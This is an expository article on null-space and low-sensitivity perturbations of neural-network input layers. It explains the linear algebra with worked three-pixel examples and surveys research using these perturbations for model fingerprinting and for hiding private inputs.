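# Null-Space Perturbations of Neural Networks for Model Fingerprinting and Input Privacy

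## Null spaces, model fingerprints and private inputs

A null-space perturbation is a change to a neural network's input that the network's weights cancel, so the output stays exactly or almost the same. Many networks allow such changes because their first layer has more inputs than outputs. Networks with different weights generally cancel different changes. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to use this in two ways. The owner of a model can use the cancelled changes to recognise a copy of it. Someone with a sensitive photograph or text can hide it by adding changes that the intended network cancels but that make it unrecognisable to people or other networks.

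### What a layer discards

A neural network takes a vector, or list of numbers, as input. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, becomes a vector of 784 brightness values, which is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The network passes this vector through a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (numbers learned in training), usually adds a fixed vector called the bias, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The convolutional layers of image networks, which slide a small filter across the picture, are equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix with many repeated entries.

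The multiplication can lose information. For example, a first layer whose weight matrix W has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) computes two sums from a three-pixel image: the first pixel plus the second, and the second plus the third. For the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), this gives Wx = (0.7, 1.4). Raising the first and third pixels and lowering the second, all by the same amount, leaves both sums unchanged. In vector terms, v = (1, -1, 1) satisfies Wv = 0, so W(x + 10v) = Wx + 10Wv = (0.7, 1.4), even though x + 10v = (10.2, -9.5, 10.9) looks nothing like x. The bias, the nonlinear function and every later layer receive the same two numbers, so the final output is the same whatever those layers do.

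The null space of a matrix is the set of all vectors that it sends to zero. For W, these are the multiples of v, which form a line in three-dimensional space. By the rank-nullity theorem, the dimension of the set of outputs (the rank) plus the dimension of the null space (the nullity) equals the number of columns, which here gives 2 + 1 = 3. If a matrix has more columns than rows, its nullity is at least the difference. The null spaces of real first layers vary greatly in size, and some contain only the zero vector.

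The directions at right angles to the null space make up the row space, which the course notes *The Four Fundamental Subspaces* describe as its orthogonal complement. Every input splits in exactly one way into a null part and a row part. Multiplying x and v entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.2 - 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.6. Dividing this by the same sum for v with itself, 3, gives 0.2, and scaling v by 0.2 gives the null part of x, (0.2, -0.2, 0.2). The row part is the remainder, (0, 0.7, 0.7). Fed to the layer alone, the row part gives the same output as x, (0.7, 1.4), because a linear layer responds only to the row part of its input.

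A null vector can have any size in the algebra, but an image's pixel values are bounded. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the multiple of v added to x must lie between -0.2 and 0.1, because below that range the first pixel goes negative and above it the third exceeds 1. A real image has far more directions to combine, which leaves more room, but the limit remains. A claim that some perturbation works "regardless of magnitude" therefore applies to images only while the pixels stay within their allowed range.

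Real weight matrices also shrink many input directions almost to zero. Every matrix has a set of principal input directions, perpendicular to one another, and stretches each by a fixed factor called its singular value. W stretches (1, 2, 1) by √3, about 1.73; it stretches (1, 0, -1) by 1, and v by 0. Singular value decomposition computes these directions and factors. Li and Short (2025) use it in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* to obtain a null space by keeping the directions with factor zero. Keeping the directions with small factors as well gives a low-sensitivity subspace. If none of its singular values exceeds 0.01, a perturbation of length 1 inside it changes the layer's output by at most 0.01. This subspace offers more directions than the null space, but the layer does not cancel perturbations in it exactly.

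### Harmless and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial examples are better known than null-space perturbations and have the opposite effect. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network answer wrongly. Suppose the rest of the three-pixel network adds the layer's two outputs and answers "bright" when the total exceeds 2.2 and "dark" otherwise. The image x gives 2.1, so the answer is "dark". Adding 0.02 times (1, 2, 1) to x changes no pixel by more than 0.04, but it raises the total to 2.22 and changes the answer to "bright". Adding 10v instead, a change about 350 times as long, leaves the total at 2.1.

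In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call a change that leaves the network's output exactly the same a "harmless perturbation". They compared harmless perturbations with adversarial ones and random noise on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. At the smallest size they tried, adversarial perturbations changed the network's raw outputs by 6.2 on average (root mean squared error), and random noise changed them by 0.12. Harmless perturbations 32 times that size changed them by less than 0.00000000000001, which is rounding error.

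For identifying models, a more important difference is how often a perturbation has the same effect on other networks. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which Li and Short take as a sign that these examples reflect the data as well as the model. A null space comes from one particular weight matrix. Two networks may share a few harmless directions, but Chen and colleagues expect that a perturbation harmless to one network will usually disturb another.

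### From a defect to a tool

The early work treated all this as a fault. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that classifiers are too sensitive to changes that should not matter and also too insensitive to changes that should. They defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that a person would put in a different class while the network's output stays the same. (A harmless perturbation need not go that far; the definition does not mention people at all.)

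To make such examples, they built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into class scores plus a large set of leftover numbers that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one image with the leftovers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first, across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-152, an ordinary network, has no exact inverse, but a step-by-step search produced the same failure with approximately matching scores. They attributed much of the problem to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few suffice. Training networks to withstand small perturbations, the usual form of robustness, does not fix this. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial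 Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

These invariances belong to the whole network, and they can differ from image to image. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, linked the problem to the null spaces of individual weight matrices, partly because of experience with handwriting recognition in the 1990s. To detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, they scored each input by dividing the length of its row part by the length of the whole input. A low score marks an outlier. In the three-pixel example, x scores 0.94 and x + 10v scores 0.06, even though the layer gives both the same output.

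Cook and colleagues added the score to the training objective of a small classifier, which worked on features from a larger network, and trained it on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed. On average over all 252 ways of choosing five known and five unknown classes, the method beat several dedicated outlier detectors and lost to three others, including a simple one that measures distance to the nearest known examples. Detection remained the main use of null spaces for some years. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) used them to judge how well a model generalises, but the earlier work it reviews consists mostly of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

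The purpose changed with the first version of *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, posted in February 2024. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that Jacobsen's group had a similar definition. They added an exact solution for the harmless directions of a linear layer and proposed two uses, model fingerprints and hidden images. Li and Short then extended the null space from single matrices to a whole network, and made images that people see as one thing but the network labels as another.

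Two further papers made the method more widely applicable by replacing exact null spaces with low-sensitivity directions, which change a model's output only slightly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, used these directions to make images that only one model can read, and Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, applied the idea to language-model prompts. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, replaced vector addition with other transformations, such as rotating a molecule. There may be few or no rotations that leave a model's output unchanged for every molecule, but there are generally many that do so for any one molecule. Bradshaw calls the set of transformations that leave the output unchanged for a given input the null fibre of that input.

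### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

Here, a fingerprint is an identifying property that a model already has and that an examiner can read without altering the model, while a watermark is one that somebody deliberately adds to a model or a piece of data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in their survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, and complain that the literature does not use the terms consistently. For example, one paper uses "instructional fingerprinting" for training a model to give a set reply to a secret trigger, and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". By the standard of *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025), any method that changes the training process is a watermark, regardless of its name. The null space of a finished model is then a fingerprint, but a pattern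 that a developer puts into the null space by shaping the weights is a watermark.

White-box access to a model lets someone read its weights, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and see outputs. Liu and colleagues also list a grey-box case, in which some internal information is exposed. Anyone who can read the weights of two models can compare them directly, but companies that sell access to closed models do not share the weights, which *FIT-Print* (2025) describes as the severe practical limit of white-box fingerprinting.

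Null-space fingerprints can partly get around it. The owner already has the original model's weights, so they can compute the null space and send the suspect model a probe, an input designed to test for the fingerprint. In the small example, the owner would submit x and x + 0.1v and compare the answers. If the suspect's first layer is W, the answers match. If its rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) instead, the layer's first output changes from 1.1 to 1.3, which will normally change the final answer. How visible that change is depends on whether the suspect model returns detailed scores or just a label.

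### Who holds the weights, and who is the opponent

When null spaces are used to identify a model, the owner holds the original weights and the opponent usually holds a copy. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes this situation for watermarks, with an owner who licenses out an expensive model. The opponent wants to erase the owner's watermark, add a rival one or replace it, and can retrain the copy to do so. But the opponent has limited data and computing power and will not accept a large loss of accuracy. A fingerprint faces much the same threats. It also has a problem of its own, because anyone with a copy of the weights can compute the same null vectors as the owner. Producing them is evidence of access to the model, as Bradshaw puts it, but does not show who created it.

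Proposals for hiding an input differ in whom they hide it from. In Chen and colleagues' setting, a user who can read the model's weights disguises an image on their own computer and sends it to an outside server that runs the same model. The disguise is meant to hide the image from people. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the data owner has white-box access to one authorised model, which is the only model meant to be able to use the protected input. The opponents run other models, which the owner knows nothing about. Those models may share the authorised model's design but not its weights, and the opponents may clean up the protected inputs or retrain on them.

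Cao and colleagues defend against a harder opponent, the server itself, which holds every weight of the language model, follows the agreed procedure and logs everything it receives. The user has a secret key and a small program that disguises each prompt. A trusted third party trains this program with the server's cooperation. Bradshaw starts with an easier case, in which the sender and receiver share a secret model and an eavesdropper has neither the model nor the transformation used. For a hospital that sends patient data to the company that owns the diagnostic model, Bradshaw also uses a trusted third party, who computes the disguises and keeps them from the company.

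The roles matter because an opponent who knows the weights can undo part of the disguise. Suppose an opponent intercepts x + 0.1v = (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) and knows W. They can compute the row part, (0, 0.7, 0.7), directly. The original must be that plus some multiple of v, and since pixels lie between 0 and 1, the multiple lies between 0 and 0.3. An opponent without W can't do this calculation. In a reconstruction attack, an opponent tries to recover the original from its protected form or from the model's internal features, and can also use what they know about how ordinary images or sentences look.

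## Computing the perturbations that a first layer ignores exactly

Computing the null space of a network's first layer starts with the first-layer operator, the single matrix A that maps the whole input to the layer's whole output before the bias and nonlinearity.

### From weights to null vectors

In a dense layer, where every output depends on every input, the weight matrix is already the first-layer operator. For a convolutional layer, a model file contains only the small filters, or kernels, so the examiner has to build the matrix A from them. The appendix to *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* does this one row at a time. A kernel placed over one patch of the image multiplies each pixel there by a weight and adds up the results, so the corresponding row has the kernel's weights in the columns for those pixels and zeros everywhere else. Sliding the kernel over the image gives one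 row for each position, and stacking the rows from all the kernels completes the matrix. Many networks also pad the image with a border of zeros, and weights that fall on this border are left out of the row.

The three-pixel matrix W is an operator of this kind. Its rows, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), come from sliding the kernel (1, 1) over three pixels one pixel at a time. If the network pads the image with a zero after the third pixel, the kernel fits in one more position and the matrix gains the row (0, 0, 1). The vector v = (1, -1, 1) then changes the third output, and the null space contains only the zero vector. If the kernel instead moves two pixels at a time (a stride of two) without padding, only the row (1, 1, 0) remains, and the null space has two dimensions. So the examiner needs to know the stride and padding as well as the weights.

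Any fixed rescaling of the pixels before the first layer also belongs in A. Image networks often subtract an average from each colour channel, then divide by a number that differs between channels. The subtraction cancels, as a bias does, but the division affects which changes to the raw pixels lie in the null space.

The examiner then computes the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal input directions, and Σ contains their singular values. As Li and Short do, the examiner keeps the columns whose singular value is zero. If A has more columns than rows, V also has columns with no corresponding singular value. These are null directions too, but many programs leave them out unless the user asks for the full decomposition. Both kinds of column have length 1, and together they span the null space. Rounding tends to turn an exact zero into something like 10⁻¹⁶,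 so the examiner has to choose a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. If the threshold is too high, the examiner will include directions that the layer only nearly ignores.

Any weighted sum of these basis vectors is also a null vector, and the weights can be random or chosen for a purpose. To test large perturbations, Chen and colleagues computed an adversarial perturbation and kept only the part in the null space. To hide an image, they searched for the weights that change the image most.

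Finally, the examiner runs the network on several images, with and without the perturbation, and compares the raw scores. The test should also include random noise of the same size, because an unchanged label may only mean that the network tolerates any change that small.

### How many directions there are

By the rank-nullity theorem, the null space of a layer with n inputs, m outputs and weight matrix A has n - rank(A) dimensions. This equals n - m if m is smaller than n and the rows of A are linearly independent, as Chen and colleagues expect for trained weights.

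Li and Short trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Its dense first layer turns 784 numbers into 32, so the null space has 752 dimensions. The network still labelled 99.79% of its training images correctly, using 4% of the input's dimensions. They point out that the layer sizes normally fix the dimension of the null space before training. Training determines which directions it contains. But the null spaces of any two networks with this shape share at least 752 + 752 - 784 = 720 dimensions, however different their weights are. A null vector from the shared part doesn't distinguish one network from the other.

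For a convolutional layer, Chen and colleagues give the dimension of the null space as C_in·H_in·W_in - C_out·H_out·W_out, or zero if this is negative. C is the number of channels (three for a colour image, and one per kernel in the output), and H and W are the height and width. With a stride of s, the layer replaces each s by s block of colour pixels, which is 3s² numbers, with one number per kernel. The dimension is therefore positive only with fewer than 3 kernels at stride 1, fewer than 12 at stride 2 and fewer than 48 at stride 4. Chen and colleagues found the same limits when they varied the number of kernels in several networks for 32 by 32 colour images.

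Ordinary first layers are well over these limits. The table gives the counts for some common designs, assuming A has full rank.

| First layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Null-space dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, for 28×28 grey images | 784 | 32 | 752 |
| 64 kernels, stride 2, for 32×32 colour images | 3,072 | 16,384 | 0 |
| 64 kernels, stride 4, for 32×32 colour images | 3,072 | 4,096 | 0 |
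| 10 kernels, stride 2, for 32×32 colour images | 3,072 | 2,560 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 (64 kernels, stride 2), for 224×224 colour images | 150,528 | 802,816 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, 16×16 patches | 768 per patch | 768 per patch | 0 |
| Vision transformer, 32×32 patches | 3,072 per patch | 1,024 per patch | 2,048 per patch |

The first layer of an unmodified ResNet-50 outputs more than five numbers for each one it receives, so it has no null space. This seriously limits the exact method. To obtain a null space, Chen and colleagues altered the networks. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, they replaced the first layer, which has 64 kernels of 7 by 7 pixels, with a layer of 10 such kernels followed by a layer of 64 kernels of 3 by 3. The new first layer turns 3,072 numbers into 2,560, which leaves 512 null dimensions. Their results on images therefore describe networks deliberately given a narrow first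 layer, not the ResNets that most people use.

Chen and colleagues also looked for null spaces deeper in the networks, where some layers do have more inputs than outputs. One layer of ResNet-50 has a null space of 12,288 dimensions, and one of ResNet-18 has 2,048. But perturbations in these null spaces change the network's internal features, and someone who can only send images may be unable to produce them. They also had to remove the skip connections around these layers. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer, so a change that the layer cancels would still reach the rest of the network.

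Li and Short reach a similar conclusion about convolutional networks by treating each kernel separately. Without padding, a 3 by 3 kernel turns a 28 by 28 image into a 26 by 26 one, so its null space has 784 - 676 = 108 dimensions. A layer with six kernels ignores only the perturbations that all six ignore, so its null space is the intersection of six such spaces. Li and Short think it unlikely that this intersection contains anything but the zero vector. The same happens in the three-pixel example if we add a second kernel, (1, -1). The new kernel ignores only multiples of (1, 1, 1) and the first ignores only multiples of (1, -1, 1), so the layer ignores no nonzero perturbation.

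Li and Short prove that if the padding keeps the output as large as the input, even a single kernel leaves no null space, for almost all kernels. The kernel's central weight, a, appears in every diagonal entry of the convolution's matrix, so the matrix equals aI + B, where I is the identity matrix and B doesn't depend on a. This matrix loses rank only if -a is an eigenvalue of B, and B has finitely many eigenvalues.

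The qualification "almost all" is correct, and it applies to the formula for convolutions too. Chen and colleagues require that no kernel be a combination of the others and that the kernels be at least as wide as the stride, since otherwise some pixels go unread. These conditions don't quite guarantee that the formula holds. Six different 3 by 3 edge detectors, each with weights that sum to zero, can meet both conditions. Without padding, they produce 4,056 outputs from 784 pixels, but all six ignore a uniform brightening of the image. Trained weights will rarely sum to exactly zero, but it is safer to compute the rank of A than to rely on the formula.

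Vision transformers are easier to analyse because they cut the image into square patches that don't overlap and multiply each patch by the same matrix. In one common design, a patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels is a vector of 768 numbers, which the matrix turns into another 768 numbers. If that square matrix has full rank, it has no null space. Another design uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and turns 3,072 numbers into 1,024, which leaves at least 2,048 null dimensions in each patch. A 224 by 224 image has 49 such patches, so at least 100,352 of its 150,528 dimensions are null. An examiner can find them all by decomposing the one small matrix, and can choose the perturbation in each patch independently. These counts come only from the matrix sizes, but they suggest that transformers with large patches suit the exact method much better than ResNets do.

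### Splitting any perturbation in two

A perturbation δ, like an input, splits into a null part and a row part. If U is now the matrix whose columns are the null-space basis vectors, then P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ projects any vector onto the null space. For the perpendicular unit vectors that the singular value decomposition gives, P simplifies to UUᵀ. Chen and colleagues use P to compute the null part, Pδ, and the row part, δ - Pδ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts sum to the squared length of δ, so the row part is the shortest perturbation that has the same effect on the layer as δ.

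For example, adding (0.02, 0.04, 0.02) to the three-pixel image x changed the network's answer from "dark" to "bright". Adding 0.05v to this perturbation gives (0.07, -0.01, 0.07), which is more than twice as long and has a different pattern. But it still raises each of the layer's two outputs by 0.06, so it has the same effect on the answer. Adding any other multiple of v would also leave the effect unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of an adversarial perturbation is a poor measure of its strength, and that researchers should look at the part that changes the layer's outputs.

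The split also shows how much of an ordinary disturbance a layer ignores. If random noise is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, the null part's share of the noise's squared length equals, on average, the null space's share of the input dimensions. That share is a sixth (512 of 3,072) in the altered ResNets and 96% in Li and Short's dense network.

### What the later layers add

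The null space of the first layer doesn't include every perturbation that a network ignores. Chen and colleagues call a perturbation δ harmless for a single input x if f(x + δ) = f(x). Li and Short use a stricter definition, in which the null space N(f) of a nonlinear map f contains a vector v only if f(x + av) = f(x) for every input x and every number a. Requiring this for every a excludes vectors that leave the output unchanged only at certain sizes. For example, adding 2π to a number never changes its sine, but adding π usually does.

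Checking every input and every a directly is impossible, so Li and Short split the network into two stages, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where the first stage, f₁, is linear. They call the null space of f₁ a partial null space of f. It always lies inside N(f), because f₂ receives the same numbers with or without the perturbation. They also prove that some split makes the partial null space equal to N(f), but the proof doesn't provide a way to find that split in a trained network. They state without proof that using the first layer's matrix as f₁ gives all of N(f) in most cases.

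The three-pixel network is an exception if it has no nonlinear function. It adds the first layer's two outputs, and the vector (1, 0, -1) raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total does not change. N(f) therefore has two dimensions, while the null space of the first layer has one. A ReLU between the layer and the sum removes the exception. A large enough multiple of (1, 0, -1) pushes the second output below zero. The ReLU replaces that output with zero, so it no longer cancels the rise in the first.

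The ReLU allows further harmless perturbations, but only for particular inputs. Chen and colleagues show that a ReLU ignores a change to its input exactly when positive values stay the same and all other values stay at or below zero. Suppose the three-pixel layer adds a bias of -1.45 to its second output. For the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), this output is -0.05, which the ReLU turns into zero. The third pixel affects only this output, so it can rise by up to 0.05 or fall by any amount without changing what the ReLU returns. But for the image (0.2, 0.8, 0.9), the second output is 0.25, so any change to the third pixel changes the ReLU's output.

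Other layers also ignore some changes to their inputs. Average pooling replaces each small window of features with their average, so it ignores changes that add up to zero within every window. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so it ignores changes that leave every window's maximum the same. Softmax, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, ignores a constant added to all the scores. Functions that always give different outputs for different inputs, such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the leaky ReLU, ignore no changes. Batch normalisation doesn't ignore any either, because in a trained network it is normally a fixed rescaling.

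A change that a later layer would ignore is useful only if some change to the input can cause it, which is a strong restriction in ResNet-50. If 150,528 of the first layer's 802,816 outputs (only 19%) are positive after normalisation for some image, they will normally determine every pixel, so the ReLU adds no harmless perturbations for that image. The max pooling that follows may still add some, because it reduces the 802,816 numbers to 200,704, and some of those are zero or repeat the same maximum.

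Chen and colleagues show that the harmless perturbations for a given input are the union of those that each layer ignores, and that this set can only grow from one layer to the next. This set is the additive counterpart of what Bradshaw calls the null fibre. The first layer's null space is still the better starting point for an examiner who wants a perturbation that works for every test image and can be scaled freely, because the larger set changes with the image.

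### From exact algebra to image files

Chen and colleagues compared perturbations on ResNet-50 at six sizes, given here as multiples of ε, which is 8/255 of the pixel range in their experiments. The table shows the average change in the network's raw outputs.

| Perturbation | ε | 2ε | 4ε | 8ε | 16ε | 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 5.00 |
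| Adversarial | 6.20 | 6.32 | 5.54 | 5.61 | 6.66 | 11.27 |
| Harmless (×10⁻¹⁵) | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |

The harmless perturbations behave as the theorem predicts, with errors about the size expected from 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits. Most networks run with less precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about seven digits, the errors would be many millions of times larger, though still tiny. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, rounding can change each number by up to 0.4%. A null perturbation works because large positive and negative terms cancel, and rounding leaves an error that grows with the size of the perturbation.

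A bigger problem is that a perturbation can push pixels outside the allowed range. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues increased their harmless perturbations to 256ε, about eight times the range from black to white, and the networks' accuracy didn't change. This confirms the algebra, but no ordinary image file can store such a picture. Software that receives a pixel outside the range usually clips it to the nearest allowed value. Clipping is another perturbation, and it normally has a row part, so it changes the layer's output. In the three-pixel example, x + 0.3v is (0.5, 0.2, 1.2), and clipping the last pixel to 1 changes the output from (0.7, 1.4) to (0.7, 1.2).

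To limit this, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for every pixel outside the range when they search for a perturbation that hides an image, but the penalty doesn't rule such pixels out. Shrinking the whole perturbation until every pixel fits is safer, because a smaller multiple of a null vector is still a null vector. Li and Short do this when they combine the null part of one image with the row part of another. The row part alone can exceed the range. With pixel values from -1 to 1, they found that the largest scaling factor that kept a row part in range averaged 0.71 over the 60,000 MNIST training images and was 0.40 in the worst case.

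The room left for a perturbation depends on the image. If the first two of three pixels are black, as in (0, 0, 0.5), no nonzero multiple of v is allowed, because adding v makes the second pixel negative and subtracting it makes the first one negative. Drawings and digits on a plain black or white background impose many such constraints. A photograph with mostly middle tones leaves more freedom.

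Even a perturbation that fits the range usually can't be saved exactly, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding a null vector to whole numbers usually moves it out of the null space. If the rows of the three-pixel layer were (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), for example, the null vectors would be the multiples of (2, -1, 1). A perturbation of (10.6, -5.3, 5.3) brightness levels would round to (11, -5, 5), changing the first output by one level, or 1/255. Rounding changes each pixel by at most half a level, so it changes each output of the layer by at most 1/510 times the sum of the absolute values of that output's weights. The final scores will normally change very little, but an examiner who uploads image files has to allow for the difference.

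A perturbation calculated for 224 by 224 pixels generally stops being null if the service first crops or resizes the image. If the examiner knows the exact procedure and it is linear, as ordinary resizing is apart from rounding, they can include it in the first-layer operator and recalculate the null space. However, shrinking a colour photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 reduces 3,000,000 numbers to 150,528, which alone produces at least 2,849,472 null dimensions. Every model that uses the same resizing shares these dimensions, so they can be used to hide things from a person looking at the full-size photograph, but not to tell one model from another.

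Lossy compression is harder to include. JPEG divides the image into small blocks, describes each one as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones. This rounding depends on the image as well as the perturbation, so no single matrix describes it. The rounding can remove parts of a null perturbation, and what remains is not generally a null vector. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this and leaves only the rounding to whole brightness levels.

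## Finding perturbations that a network nearly ignores

If a first layer has no null space, as in the standard ResNet-50, an examiner who doesn't want to alter the network must accept a small change in the output or look for perturbations that work for only one input.

### The least harmful perturbation

Even if every perturbation changes a layer's output, some direction changes it least. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen and colleagues define the least harmful perturbation as the unit vector δ that makes Aδ shortest, where A is the first-layer operator. The squared length of Aδ is δᵀAᵀAδ, which is smallest when δ is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvector is also the principal input direction with the smallest singular value, and its eigenvalue is the square of that singular value.

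In the three-pixel example, padding added the row (0, 0, 1) and removed the null space. AᵀA then has eigenvalues of about 0.20, 1.55 and 3.25, and the least harmful perturbation is (0.74, -0.59, 0.33). The padded layer shrinks this perturbation to 0.45 of its length, and the old null vector v to 0.58.

Chen and colleagues scaled up the least harmful perturbation on ResNet-50 and measured the average change in the raw outputs. The change grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size, from 0.0003 at size ε to 0.0013 at 4ε and 0.0105 at 32ε. Gaussian noise of size 32ε changed the outputs by 5.0, nearly 500 times as much. The algebra guarantees only that the first layer's output changes by the smallest singular value times the perturbation's length. Later layers could amplify that change, but these measurements suggest that ResNet-50's later layers mostly don't amplify it.

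For 32 by 32 colour images, AᵀA has 3,072 rows and columns, and an ordinary computer can find its eigenvectors in seconds. For 224 by 224 images it has 150,528, and storing it in 32-bit numbers would take about 90 gigabytes. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) avoids storing the matrix by using power iteration and a spectral shift. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by AᵀA and rescales it, until the vector points in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, b. Multiplying by A means running the convolution, and multiplying by Aᵀ means running its transpose, so the examiner never has to build either matrix. The shift then replaces AᵀA with bI - AᵀA, which reverses the order of the eigenvalues. In the three-pixel example, they become 3.05, 1.69 and 0, so a second run of power iteration converges to the perturbation that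 changes the output least. The method is slow when the smallest eigenvalues are close together, but then any mixture of their directions changes the output nearly as little as the best one.

The result is a single pattern, and the examiner can change only its strength. That may be enough for a probe, but hiding a photograph takes many more directions.

### Directions below a threshold

Wang and colleagues obtain more directions by using the low-sensitivity subspace, which includes every direction whose singular value is at most a threshold τ. To generate a perturbation, they draw a random weight for each of the k directions, sum the weighted directions and scale the result to the desired strength.

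The formula in their definition limits the sum of the singular values to τ, while the text and proofs limit each singular value to τ. With a threshold of 0.01 and 64 singular values of 0.001, the first rule keeps ten directions and the second keeps all 64. Their guarantee uses the second rule. If k directions are combined using random weights with standard deviation σ, the layer's output changes by less than τ√(kσ² + t) with probability at least 1 - 2kσ⁴/t². They describe t as a small positive number, but for k = 83 and σ = 1 the probability bound is uninformative unless t exceeds 12.9. A simpler bound on the change, τ times the perturbation's length, always holds. Noise with a typical size of a tenth of the pixel range on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 39. With Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.0001, such noise built from these directions would change the layer's output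 by at most 0.004.

They report the singular values of two widely used first layers. The last column gives the number of directions needed to reach 95% and 99% of the spectral energy. Spectral energy normally means the sum of the squared singular values.

| First-layer matrix | Largest | Mean | Median | Smallest | Directions for 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 64 × 147 | 3.82 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.00000008 | 23 / 32 |
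| ViT-Base, 768 × 768 | 9.57 | 0.57 | 0.048 | 0.00004 | 90 / 106 |

ViT-Base, a vision transformer, stretches half of its 768 directions less than 1/200 as much as the direction it stretches most. Setting the threshold at the median stretch factor would count about 384 directions per patch as nearly ignored. A perturbation of length 1 could then change the patch's output by up to 0.048, which is 480 times the change allowed by a threshold of 0.0001.

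### Overlapping patches

The ResNet-50 matrix in this table maps one patch of 7 by 7 colour pixels (147 numbers) to the 64 outputs for that patch, so it isn't the operator for the whole first layer. A 64 by 147 matrix has at least 83 null dimensions, even though the layer as a whole should have none. Wang and colleagues cut the image into such patches ("unfolding"), construct a perturbation for each one and then "fold" the patches back into an image, but they don't prove that the result is still null.

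In general it isn't, because the patches overlap. According to the documentation for PyTorch, the library whose unfolding function they mention, folding adds up the values from all the patches that contain a pixel, so it doesn't reverse unfolding when patches overlap.

A perturbation of a whole image is null exactly when every patch cut from it is null, and folding separately chosen null patches doesn't ensure this. For example, the unpadded three-pixel layer applies the kernel (1, 1) to pixels 1 and 2 and then to pixels 2 and 3, so (1, -1) is a null direction for a single patch. Giving both patches this perturbation and folding them produces (1, -1, 0) + (0, 1, -1) = (1, 0, -1), which changes the layer's outputs by 1 and -1. More generally, folding a(1, -1) and b(1, -1) gives (a, b - a, -b), which changes the outputs by b and -a, so the result is null only when a and b are both zero. The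 layer does have a nonzero null vector, (1, -1, 1), whose patches (1, -1) and (-1, 1) are both null and have the same value at the shared pixel.

ResNet-50 has far more overlap. Its 7 by 7 patches start two pixels apart, so pixels away from the border lie in about 12 patches on average. Perturbing a single patch doesn't avoid the overlap, because 48 other patches contain some of its pixels. The pattern's 147 numbers would therefore have to satisfy 49 × 64 = 3,136 equations.

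At stride 2, the formula from Chen and colleagues leaves no null space if the layer has at least 12 kernels and the operator has full rank. ResNet-50's 64 kernels are not really independent, because the smallest singular value in the table is almost zero. But the median is 0.59, so at least 32 singular values are that large, and the layer computes at least 32 independent numbers for each patch, well over the 12 required. The layer might still ignore a few special patterns, but the 83 null dimensions of the patch don't carry over to the whole image.

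If each patch gets its own random null pattern, about 92% of the squared length of what a patch receives after folding comes from its neighbours' patterns. If those contributions pointed in random directions, about 40% of the total squared length would lie in the patch's row space, compared with 44% for ordinary random noise, so folding would remove nearly all the benefit. The real loss is probably smaller, because a trained first layer responds to particular textures and colours, and if it ignores a fine texture in one position, it often still mostly ignores it when shifted by two pixels. This could be why ResNet-50's accuracy hardly fell in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they report accuracy rather than the change in the first layer's output.

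A safer approach is to apply the threshold to the singular values of the whole first-layer operator. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) gives a formula for these values that also works with strides above 1. The formula assumes a periodic convolution, which treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. A Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, then splits the operator's matrix into many small, independent ones. ResNet-50 would have 12,544 of these, each 64 by 12, which together give all 150,528 singular values. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of channels, but a first layer has few. Real networks usually pad with zeros instead of joining the edges, so the examiner should check the resulting perturbations by running the actual layer.

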